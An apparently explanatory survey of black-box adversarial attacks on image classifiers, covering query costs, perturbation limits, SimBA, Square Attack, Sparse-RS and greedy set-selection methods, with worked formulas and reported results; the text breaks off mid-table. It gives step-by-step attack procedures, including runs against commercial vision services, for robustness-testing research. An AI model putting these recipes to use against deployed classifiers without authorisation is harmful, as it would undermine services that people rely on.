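# Greedy search for adversarial inputs when only a model's outputs can be seen: query costs, local optima and noisy scores

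## The search problem: what can be seen, changed and spent

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Its input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. Inception-v3, a Google network used as the target in many experiments in this field, takes pictures 299 pixels wide and 299 high, so its input has 268,203 numbers.

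An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a picture, that makes a classifier give a wrong output. A person would still name the right class for the changed picture, and often would not notice the change. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which changes will cause an error, but someone who can only submit pictures and read the outputs has to find them by trial and error.

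Researchers run such experiments mostly to find out how robust a model is, because they have few other ways to do it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers tend to adopt protections because they appear to work in practice. Testing a protection therefore means trying to break it. Finding a perturbation proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that this particular search found nothing in the number of tries it made. Searches that read only outputs can also expose weaknesses that some defences conceal. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient information an attacker would use to calculate a perturbation. The perturbations may still exist, and a search that doesn't use gradients can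 find them.

### What the searcher can see

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, showing how fast an output changes as that number increases. NIST's broader definition of a white-box attack also includes the training data. NIST says it studies this case to test systems against the worst adversary they could meet.

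With black-box access, the searcher can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or gradients. A query is one submitted input together with the output the model returns. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) counts queries the same way and lists nineteen black-box methods that appeared between February 2016 and August 2019.

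How much a query reveals depends on the service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) took its examples from commercial products of the time. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to 1. Google Photos attached labels to pictures without any scores. This is called label-only access, because the model returns its chosen class but no probabilities. It makes searching much harder, since a small change to a picture rarely alters the label, and a query that returns the same label gives almost no guidance. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on attacks that read probabilities because they are generally stronger than label-only attacks and harder to defend against.

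A searcher can also avoid most queries by training a surrogate model that imitates the target and calculating perturbations on the surrogate. Ilyas and colleagues note that these perturbations do not always work on the target, especially when the searcher wants one particular wrong answer.

### The problem as a formula

Write $x_0$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct class and $p_c(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to class $c$ when the input is $x$. The searcher picks a score $S(x)$, a number computed from the model's outputs, and tries to push it down:

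$$\text{minimise } S(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and at most } n \text{ queries.}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, the largest change that still counts as small, and $n$ is the query budget, the most queries allowed for one input. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) states the problem in essentially this form. The search succeeds if it finds a misclassified $x$ within the perturbation limit using at most $n$ queries. The success rate is the share of inputs the model initially classifies correctly on which the search succeeds.

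The query budget reflects practical limits. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged more than 2.40 US dollars per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries against one picture would have cost about 2,400 dollars. Time and rate limits also restrict the number of queries. Some defenders check the query history for signs of an ongoing search, which Fu and colleagues note also limits how many queries a searcher can make.

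There are two usual choices of score. One is simply the probability of the correct class, $p_y(x)$. (Many papers use its negative logarithm, the cross-entropy loss, and push that up; it ranks candidates in the same order.) The other is the margin, the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival:

$$M(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{c \ne y} p_c(x).$$

The probability of the correct class and the margin can favor different changes. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Change A turns these into 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and change B turns them into 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04. A searcher who watches the probability of "cat" prefers A. A searcher who watches the margin prefers B, which is closer to a wrong answer because it cuts the gap from 0.50 to 0.28, while A cuts it only to 0.40. The margin also shows when the search has succeeded, because the model's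 prediction has changed once the margin drops below zero. A probability of 0.40 for the correct class doesn't show this, since the answer may be right or wrong depending on how the other 0.60 is spread.

Chen and colleagues took logarithms of the class probabilities before subtracting. A well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class, and then the plain margin barely moves. If the correct class falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 and a single rival takes up the difference, the plain margin falls from 0.9998 to 0.998, while the margin in natural logarithms falls from 9.2 to 6.9. With only two classes, the logarithm never changes which of two candidates scores better, but it does change the size of the difference between them, which matters to methods that use that size.

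The goal so far has been untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted search seeks one chosen wrong class $t$. Its score is either the probability of $t$, which the search tries to raise, or the gap between $t$ and the most likely other class. This is strictly harder, as Ilyas and colleagues say, because reaching a different wrong class counts as failure. Researchers therefore allow more queries for targeted searches. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted search on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 100,000 for a targeted one. A method can also fall between the two goals. The one in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) has no fixed target, but at every query it aims at the wrong class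 that is currently most likely.

### How much may change

Two definitions of a "small" change are common. The per-pixel limit caps the change to each number. The Euclidean limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Moving every pixel by 8 could give 108, 142 and 208. The largest single change is then 8, and the Euclidean distance from the original is $\sqrt{64+64+64}$, or about 13.9. If only the middle pixel changes, rising by 13, the largest single change and the Euclidean distance are both 13. A per-pixel limit of 8 therefore allows only the first change, and a Euclidean limit of 13.5 allows only the second. The pictures allowed by the per-pixel limit form a cube centred on the original,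 and those allowed by the Euclidean limit form a ball. The first change lies at one of the cube's eight corners, because every pixel has moved by the full 8.

The two measures can give very different values for the same change to a real picture. If all 268,203 numbers of an Inception-v3 input move by 8, the Euclidean distance is over 4,000. A success rate under one kind of limit is therefore a poor guide to the success rate under the other. Chen and colleagues used Euclidean distance and added its square to the score as a penalty instead of setting a hard limit. Moon and colleagues, and Ilyas and colleagues, used per-pixel limits, which for ImageNet were 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, is 8 out of 255.

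Either limit only approximates what a person would overlook, and Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity an open question. If the limit is too high, the problem becomes trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn the whole picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

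### The white-box yardstick

To judge a black-box search it helps to know how many pictures have an adversarial perturbation within the limit at all. Nobody can settle this exactly for a large network, so researchers compare with projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method for somebody with white-box access. Mądry and colleagues write one step of it as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big),$$

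where $L$ is a loss that grows as the model does worse on the correct class. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which each number should move, the sign function throws away everything except up or down, and each number then moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any number that has gone past the limit. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. (The name says "descent" although the loss climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

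They treated PGD as the strongest gradient-based method because of an experiment in which they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other such method would find much better solutions. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out isolated better points.

PGD's success rate is not a strict upper bound for black-box search, though Moon and colleagues labelled it an upper bound in their experiments. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained to resist perturbations, PGD succeeded on 47.2% of pictures and Moon and colleagues' black-box search on 48.0%. Like other local searches, PGD can stall, and running it with more steps and restarts can find more adversarial inputs. Against Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, 40 steps from a single start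 left accuracy at 93.2%, while 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%.

Comparing a black-box result with PGD's success rate on the same network is still useful, because the same result can mean different things on different networks. On an ordinary Inception-v3 network with a limit of 0.05, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of pictures. Almost every picture there has an adversarial perturbation within the limit, so any shortfall in a black-box search is due to the search or its budget. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, a black-box success rate of 48% is about as good as an attack with full access to the weights achieves in 20 steps.

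### Estimating slopes, or just trying things

The obvious way to do without the gradient is to measure it. Raise one input number by a tiny amount $h$, query, lower it by the same amount, query again, and the difference gives the slope for that number:

$$g_i \approx \frac{S(x + h e_i) - S(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to the $i$-th number alone. This is the method of finite differences, and its drawback is the bill. Two queries per number come to 24,576 for a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and to 536,406 for an Inception-v3 input, as Chen and colleagues calculated, and that buys the gradient for one step, where a search may need hundreds. At Clarifai's 2018 price, a single step on the larger picture would have cost nearly 1,300 dollars.

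In ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone), Chen and colleagues estimated slopes for 128 numbers at a time, mostly chosen at random, and updated those straight away instead of waiting for the whole gradient. For large pictures they also searched over a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit, accepting that this smaller search space might not contain a solution. They did not need precise estimates because, as they note, methods that use only the sign of the gradient already find adversarial perturbations.

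Ilyas and colleagues estimated slopes along random directions instead, with a technique called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The searcher draws a random pattern $u$ covering the entire picture, adds a little of it, queries, subtracts the same amount, and queries again. With $m$ such patterns the estimate is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(S(x+\sigma u_i) - S(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i,$$

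with $\sigma$ setting how much of each pattern goes in. Patterns that change the score a lot get a large weight, those that leave it alone get almost none, and over many draws the average approaches the true gradient. Fifty patterns cannot come close to covering 268,203 numbers, so in practice the estimate misses most of the gradient. For small $\sigma$, though, it never points the wrong way overall, since each pattern enters with the sign that agrees with the slope along it. The searcher feeds the estimate into PGD in place of the real gradient.

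With a fixed query budget, the searcher must therefore choose between more steps and better-aimed ones. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps at 100 queries per estimate, or ten steps at 1,000 per estimate. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier coordinate-by-coordinate methods. NES is still used, and the 2026 diffusion-model paper adapts it along with five other methods.

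But much of this measuring seems wasted under a per-pixel limit with PGD's sign function, because the searcher uses queries to estimate every slope and then keeps only its sign. The searcher can instead propose a change, use a query to test it, and keep it if the score improves. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, still sorts black-box methods that read probabilities into these two families, gradient estimation and search. A search method has no step size to tune to an estimated gradient, and it can make progress from the first query that improves the score. It needs a good supply of changes to propose and a score that reliably shows which of two pictures is better.

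## Testing one change at a time

A searcher who tests changes directly needs a rule for which one to keep. Under the best-improvement rule, they test every available change and keep the one that lowers the score most. Under the first-improvement rule, they test changes in random order and keep the first one that lowers the score.

Best-improvement uses 6,144 queries per step on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, because the picture has 3,072 numbers and each can go up or down by a fixed amount. First-improvement usually uses one or two, because when raising a number does not lower the score, reducing it often does. At an average of 1.5 queries per step, the searcher can take 4,096 first-improvement steps with the queries needed for one best-improvement step. The full scan is therefore worthwhile only if the best change lowers the score at least about 4,000 times as much as an average one.

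A full scan may still be worth the queries if the perturbation limit allows only a few pixels to change, because changing a pixel for a tiny gain leaves fewer changes for the pixels that matter. One scan can also guide several changes if the searcher keeps the top five or ten candidates.

### Scanning part of the picture

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017) proposes a greedy local search that scans part of the picture in each round. The score is the probability of the correct class. The searcher starts with a random 10% of the pixels, about 100 in a CIFAR-10 picture and about 5,000 in a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture. For each of these pixels, the searcher queries a copy of the picture in which only that pixel has changed, by a large and adjustable amount.

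The searcher then picks the five pixels that lowered the probability most and changes them in the actual picture, using a separate rule for the size of the change. In the next round, the candidates are all the pixels within five rows and five columns of those five. A pixel that has changed sits out the next 30 rounds. The search ends when the label changes or after 150 rounds, so it can alter at most 750 pixels. (The published pseudocode ranks the candidates in the wrong order, which would select the least useful pixels, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

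This is greedy only in a loose sense, because the test change and the real change can differ in size, and the searcher applies five changes at once without checking whether they lower the score together. The query on the new picture only shows whether the label has changed.

On CIFAR-10, the search raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63%, and the successful perturbations changed an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38 out of 1,024. If the images that were already misclassified stayed that way, the search succeeded on about 97% of the images the network had classified correctly. The error rate of VGG-19, a larger network trained on ImageNet, rose less, from 46.40% to 72.07%, which by the same calculation is a success rate of about 48%.

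The number of queries is harder to establish. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries, but their pseudocode queries a copy of the image for every candidate in every round. The first round on an ImageNet image takes about 5,000 queries and each later round up to 605 (five squares of 11 by 11 pixels), so a long run could take tens of thousands. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) list this search among the methods that try to keep the perturbation small rather than the number of queries.

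*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller scan, applying the best-improvement rule to one pixel at a time. A pixel has three colour values, and moving each up or down by the full perturbation limit gives eight combinations. The searcher queries all eight and keeps the best one if it improves on the current picture. The search visits pixels in order of the size of a surrogate model's gradient, largest first.

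With a per-pixel limit of 4 out of 255 and a budget of 20,000 queries, this search succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, using 1,997 queries on average. On ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, and the search succeeded 60.0% of the time against ResNet-50, a widely used network. Raising the budget to 100,000 queries increased the success rate to 98.1%. Within 20,000 queries, the surrogate's ordering improved the success rate by only 5.1 percentage points over a random order, which reached 54.9%.

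### SimBA, a first-improvement search

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, described a first-improvement search so simple that it fits in 20 lines of code. They called it SimBA. The searcher needs a list of directions, meaning patterns to add to the picture, and a step size $\epsilon$, which sets how much of a pattern to add. (In SimBA's formulas $\epsilon$ is this step size and not a per-pixel limit.) The search runs as follows:

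1. Query the original picture and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Draw a direction $q$ at random from the list and cross it off, so that it cannot come up again.
3. Add $\epsilon q$ to the current picture and query the result. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, keep the change and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise subtract $\epsilon q$ from the current picture and query that. If the probability has fallen, keep this change. If it has not, leave the picture as it was.
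5. Stop if the model now gives a wrong class. Otherwise return to step 2.

The directions must be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The simplest set has one direction for each number in the picture, so each step changes one colour value of one pixel. Guo and colleagues also used the patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. They kept only the lowest-frequency waves, which spread a faint, smooth change over the whole picture.

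Because the directions are at right angles and never repeat, no step can cancel an earlier one or pile up on top of it. This also gives an exact limit on the size of the perturbation. Write $\alpha_t$ for the amount added at step $t$, which is $\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or 0. After $T$ steps the perturbation is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t.$$

Squaring its length produces a term for every pair of directions, but the terms for two different directions are zero because those directions are at right angles. What remains is Pythagoras's theorem:

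$$\|\delta_T\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\epsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta_T\| \le \epsilon\sqrt{T}.$$

With a step size $\epsilon$ of 0.2, 400 steps move the picture a Euclidean distance of at most $0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4.0$. If all 400 steps went the same way, the distance would be 80. Because the maximum distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, halving $\epsilon$ lets the searcher take four times as many steps within the same distance.

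### Why random directions are good enough

Suppose the score is close to linear near the picture, so that small changes have effects in proportion to their size. With $g$ for the gradient, which the searcher cannot see, this means

$$S(x + \epsilon q) \approx S(x) + \epsilon\, g \cdot q \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(x - \epsilon q) \approx S(x) - \epsilon\, g \cdot q.$$

Unless $g \cdot q$ is zero, one of the two signs lowers the score, and trying both finds it. In a linear model, the gains from different directions add up, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and no kept step needs to be undone later.

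Guo and colleagues checked this linear approximation on ResNet-50. For random directions, they plotted how far the probability of the correct class fell as the step size grew, using the better sign for each direction. The average fall was almost proportional to the step size. One sign or the other lowered the probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions, but for only 73% of the single-pixel directions. The low-frequency directions also lowered it faster. A perfectly linear score would give nearly 100% in both cases, so the approximation is good for low-frequency changes and rougher for single pixels.

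Near-linearity also gives a rough estimate of the queries a search will need. If the margin is $M$ and each kept step reduces it by $a$ on average, the search takes about $M/a$ kept steps. At about 1.5 queries per step,

$$\text{queries} \approx 1.5 \times \frac{M}{a}.$$

If the margin is 0.9 and each kept step gains 0.003 on average, the searcher needs 300 kept steps and about 450 queries, and the picture moves a distance of about 3.5.

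The figure of 1.5 queries per step comes from trying the plus sign first and the minus sign only if plus fails. If plus works half the time, half the steps take one query and half take two. Guo and colleagues report between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update. But a direction that helps with neither sign uses two queries without producing a step. If only 73% of directions help, and plus and minus are equally likely to be the useful sign, each kept step takes about 2.2 queries. The searcher in the example would then need about 670 queries instead of 450.

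Random directions are far less effective than the gradient. In the linear model, if the slope is spread evenly over all $d$ directions, $T$ kept steps of SimBA lower the score by $\sqrt{T/d}$ times as much as a move of the same length straight down the gradient. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 has 150,528 numbers, so 400 kept steps lower the score by only about 5% as much as a searcher with white-box access could over the same distance. That is often enough because ordinary classifiers are so easy to fool. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that the exact direction matters little when the boundary between two classes is close. Low-frequency directions do better because the slope along them is steeper.

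### How SimBA performed

For their main test, Guo and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They used a step size of 0.2 and allowed 10,000 iterations for an untargeted search and 30,000 for a targeted one, with the target class drawn at random. The low-frequency version started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added another thirty-second whenever it had tried them all. They compared both versions with NES, the gradient-estimation method of Ilyas and colleagues.

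| Search | Goal | Average queries | Success rate | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Untargeted | 28,174 | 85.4% | 8.27 |
| SimBA, single pixels | Untargeted | 1,665 | 98.6% | 3.98 |
| SimBA, low frequencies | Untargeted | 1,283 | 97.8% | 3.06 |
| NES | Targeted | 20,614 | 98.7% | 11.39 |
| SimBA, single pixels | Targeted | 7,899 | 100% | 9.53 |
| SimBA, low frequencies | Targeted | 8,824 | 96.5% | 7.04 |

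The untargeted average for low frequencies is 1,283 queries in the paper's table but 1,232 in its text. The medians were lower, at 944 queries for single pixels and 582 for low frequencies, because a few difficult pictures took very many queries. Low frequencies made the search faster on most pictures but made it fail on some.

This comparison probably understates how well NES can perform. NES needed more queries for untargeted searches than for targeted ones, even though targeted searches are harder. Guo and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which may not have suited the untargeted test. The strongest rival in that test was Bandits-TD, a gradient-estimation method that reuses information from earlier queries. It took 5,251 queries on average but succeeded on only 80.5% of pictures.

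The distances can be used to roughly check the number of queries per kept step. An average distance of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 kept steps of 0.2, and the median single-pixel search took 944 queries, or about 2.4 per kept step, close to the 2.2 calculated above. For low frequencies the same calculation gives about 2.5, well above 1.5. The share of helpful directions therefore probably falls as the search moves away from the original picture, so an estimate based on 1.5 queries per step will tend to be too low.

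SimBA's success rates were also measured without a tight limit on perturbation size. The cap of 10,000 iterations guarantees only that the distance stays below 20. The average was far smaller, but a picture that needed a large perturbation still counted as a success. Results also depended on the network, and some pictures took more than 10,000 queries against Inception-v3. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, a targeted search took 322 queries on average with single pixels and 353 with low frequencies, so using low frequencies no longer helped.

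Guo and colleagues also tried SimBA on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, in 2019. Since the service gave probabilities only for its top labels, they used the largest probability among the original picture's top three labels as the score. The search succeeded when all three labels had disappeared. It succeeded on 70% of 50 random pictures within 5,000 calls per picture, which would have cost 7.50 US dollars at the price they quote. A label-only method succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls.

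Fifty pictures are a small sample, and the service may have changed in the years since. Wang and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision again in 2025, along with Amazon's Rekognition, using at most 400 queries per picture. They show pictures for which confidence in the correct class fell, sometimes to zero, but do not report a success rate.

### Square Attack

SimBA changes the picture a little at a time, while *Square Attack* (2019), by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and colleagues, uses the whole perturbation limit from the start. Under a per-pixel limit, the search starts by setting every number in the picture to its upper or lower limit, in random vertical stripes. The searcher then picks a square at a random position, sets each of the three colours inside it to its upper or lower limit, and queries the new picture. The searcher keeps the square if the score improves, and otherwise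 discards it and draws another. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

This is a form of random search, an old method in which the searcher draws a random change and keeps it only if it helps. Each proposal uses one query. The method works well because it changes whole squares. One query can test a square 40 pixels wide, which covers 4,800 numbers, whereas a single-pixel step of SimBA alters one. Squares also suit image networks because the first layers combine neighbouring pixels, so a patch that shifts in one direction affects them more than scattered changes that partly cancel out.

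Attacks with full access to the weights also push most numbers to the edge of the limit, though a search that tests one change at a time keeps every number there. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 perturbations from AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes white-box attacks, and found 70.43% of the values exactly at the upper or lower limit.

*Square Attack* criticises SimBA for taking small steps that it cannot undo. SimBA never returns to a direction it has used, even if later steps have made the opposite sign better. In Square Attack, a later square can overwrite an earlier one. In the paper's separate tests of its design choices, the average number of queries fell from 401 for an unstructured variant to 73 for the complete method. Both variants are random searches with the same keep-or-discard rule, so the saving comes from proposing better changes.

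The choice of score also affects the search. Square Attack normally uses the margin, while SimBA uses the probability of the correct class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) points out that the margin steers the search towards the nearest competing class, and that the search drifts without this guidance when it uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can be the better choice in a targeted search, where the target class is already fixed.

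Recent comparisons put Square Attack ahead of SimBA, though few test the two directly. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) compares a group of users who pool their queries with one user who searches alone. In a targeted search on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the group had a smaller advantage over a lone user running Square Attack than over one running SimBA. This held even though the lone user's score was the margin, which the paper notes may be the weaker choice for a targeted search. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) uses Square Attack as a strong baseline for testing a general-purpose optimiser. Square Attack succeeded on all 300 images in the paper's test, 100 from each of three datasets.

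*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that Square Attack's performance varies between networks and datasets, that it may need many queries for complex images, and that its random proposals may be inefficient for targeted searches.

Methods that also use a surrogate model can need fewer queries still. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in a common program and ranked MCG best among those that use output probabilities. MCG trains a network in advance to generate promising perturbations. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reached 99.5% success with an average of 745 queries, compared with 1,997 for their own search, GreedyPixel. Query counts leave out the labelled data and computing time that MCG's training needs. Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but they did not report separate results for SimBA or Square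 Attack, so their tests do not show how it compares with either.

These rankings are weak evidence of which search method is best, because SimBA and Square Attack also differ in their starting point, step size, score and type of limit, and comparing the complete attacks doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) write in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that the effect of the optimisation method on score-based attacks remains under-explored.

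### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS applies random search under a different kind of limit, where the searcher may change at most $k$ pixels but may give them any colour. The changes are visible but cover very little of the picture. This limit is awkward for gradient-based methods because each pixel is either chosen or not, so the choice of pixels has no gradient to follow.

The searcher begins with $k$ random pixels and gives each an extreme colour, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off. At every step, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, gives random extreme colours to the same number of new pixels, and queries the result. If the margin has fallen, the new set replaces the old one. Early steps swap many pixels and later steps swap fewer. The number of changed pixels never exceeds the limit, so the searcher doesn't have to correct a proposal before using it.

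With 150 pixels allowed, Croce and colleagues succeeded on every ImageNet picture they tried against a VGG-16 network, using 171 queries on average and a median of 25. With only 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, and at most 10,000 queries, the network's error rate rose to 98.2%. Against ResNet-50 it rose to 95.8%. A version of PGD adapted to this limit, with white-box access, reached only 87.0% and 81.2%. (These error rates include pictures that the networks got wrong from the start.)

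The same experiment included CornerSearch, a method close to best-improvement that Croce and Matthias Hein had published in 2019. It first tests all eight extreme colours on every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries on an ImageNet picture before the search proper begins. With a budget of 600,000 queries, it brought the VGG network's error rate to 82.0%, well short of what Sparse-RS achieved with one-sixtieth as many. The comparison is approximate, because Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on 100 pictures instead of 500 as it needs so many queries, but the gap is large.

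They also calculated how long random swapping takes when the score is linear. Suppose there are $d$ possible changes, each either made or not made. The searcher may make $k$ of them and will be satisfied if all $k$ are among the best $m$. If $i$ of the current changes already belong to the best $m$, a random swap takes out one of the others with probability $(k-i)/k$. It brings in an unused good one with probability $(m-i)/(d-k)$. The expected wait for a useful swap is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities, and adding up the waits gives

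$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{k\,(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

If the searcher may make 50 of 150,528 possible changes and will accept any from the best 15,000, the formula gives about 2,300 queries, whereas measuring every change separately would take 150,528. If the searcher will accept only the best 50, the formula gives about 12 million queries, far more than the full scan. Random swapping therefore saves queries when many different sets of changes would work. The calculation applies only roughly to a neural network, and only close to the original picture, where the network behaves almost linearly.

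In their 2025 comparison, Wang and colleagues used BruSLe as the reference for methods that change few pixels and did not include Sparse-RS. With 50 pixels changed, BruSLe succeeded against a ResNet-50 on 98.0% of ImageNet pictures, using 913 queries on average. Sparse-RS achieved similar results in 2022 with the same number of pixels, but with different pictures and a different query budget, so the two results do not show which method is better.

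## Alternating between adding and removing changes

Unlike SimBA, Moon and colleagues' method can undo earlier changes. It starts with every pixel value at its lower limit, then raises values that improve the score and lowers any that have stopped helping. It moves from large blocks of pixels to small ones.

### Why every number sits at its limit

Moon and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss as the score, so here the searcher pushes the score up. Write $f(x)$ for this loss and $g_i$ for its slope along the $i$-th number. If the score is linear near the original picture, a perturbation that moves each number by $\delta_i$ gives

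$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad -\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon.$$

Each number has its own term in the sum and its own limits, so the searcher can choose each one separately. The best change is $+\epsilon$ where the slope is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, and anything in between raises the score less. For example, if three pixels have slopes of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005 and the limit is 8, moving them by 8, −8 and 8 raises the score by 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.28, while moving them half as far raises it by only 0.14. With a linear score, some corner of the cube of allowed pictures therefore scores at least as high as any other point in it.

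White-box attacks rely on the same fact. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and jumps to the corner it indicates. PGD repeats this with smaller steps. A real network's score is curved, so its best perturbation may lie inside the cube, where a search confined to corners cannot reach it. But when Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on a hardened CIFAR-10 network, most values ended up at the limit, as they did in the white-box perturbations that Wang and colleagues examined.

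Once every number must be at one limit or the other, the searcher only has to decide which numbers go up. Let $A$ be the set of numbers at $+\epsilon$, with all the rest at $-\epsilon$. The score then depends only on the set:

$$F(A) = f\Big(x_0 + \epsilon\sum_{i \in A} e_i - \epsilon\sum_{i \notin A} e_i\Big).$$

There are still far too many sets to try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are $2^{3072}$ possible sets, a number with 925 digits.

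### Adding, then removing

The marginal gain of an element is the change in score from adding it to the current set:

$$\Delta(i \mid A) = F(A \cup \{i\}) - F(A).$$

Adding an element moves one number by $2\epsilon$, from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. If the score is linear, the marginal gain is $2\epsilon g_i$ regardless of what else is in the set, so the searcher could measure each gain once, add every element with a positive gain and stop. On a real network, the gains change as the set changes, so the order of additions matters and an early addition can turn out to be a mistake.

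Greedy insertion is the best-improvement rule applied to sets. The searcher measures the gain from adding each element outside the set, adds the one with the largest gain, and repeats until no gain is positive. In greedy deletion, the searcher measures $F(A \setminus \{i\}) - F(A)$ for every element $i$ in the set, removes the one whose removal increases $F$ most, and repeats until no removal increases $F$.

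The full local search alternates between adding and removing changes until no single addition or removal can improve the score. The resulting set of changes is therefore a local optimum, for any scoring function.

Following this procedure literally takes far too many queries. To raise half the numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, the searcher would test 3,072 candidates for the first addition, 3,071 for the second and so on, for a total of about 3.5 million queries. Moon and colleagues reduce the query count by avoiding most of the repeat tests and by changing blocks of pixels instead of single numbers.

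### Diminishing returns and stored gains

A set function is submodular if it has diminishing returns. A second smoke alarm in a room adds less safety than the first. Formally, for any set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and any element $i$ outside $B$,

$$\Delta(i \mid A) \ge \Delta(i \mid B).$$

If the score has this property, an element's gain measured when the set was smaller is an upper bound on its gain now. The searcher can keep a list of the latest measured gains in descending order and retest only the element at the top. If its new gain is at least as large as the next stored value, no other element can beat it, and the searcher adds it without testing the rest. Otherwise, the searcher puts it back in the list with its new gain and tests whichever element is now on top. This technique, called lazy greedy, comes from a 1978 paper by Michel Minoux. It also works for deletion, because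 under diminishing returns the benefit of removing an element cannot grow as the set gets smaller.

To pick 32 of 64 candidates, ordinary greedy insertion uses 64 + 63 + … + 33 = 1,552 queries. If the top-ranked candidate still ranks first each time it is retested, lazy greedy uses only 95, with 64 for the first scan and one for each of the 31 later additions. In the worst case it saves nothing, because it has to retest every remaining candidate before each addition.

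### A two-pixel counterexample

The score is not submodular, as Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel counterexample. The probability of the correct class, out of two, is $1/(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$. Both pixels start at 0 and the limit on each change is 1, so each pixel ends at −1 or 1.

| Pixels raised | $x_1 + x_2$ | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
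| First only | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Both | 2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

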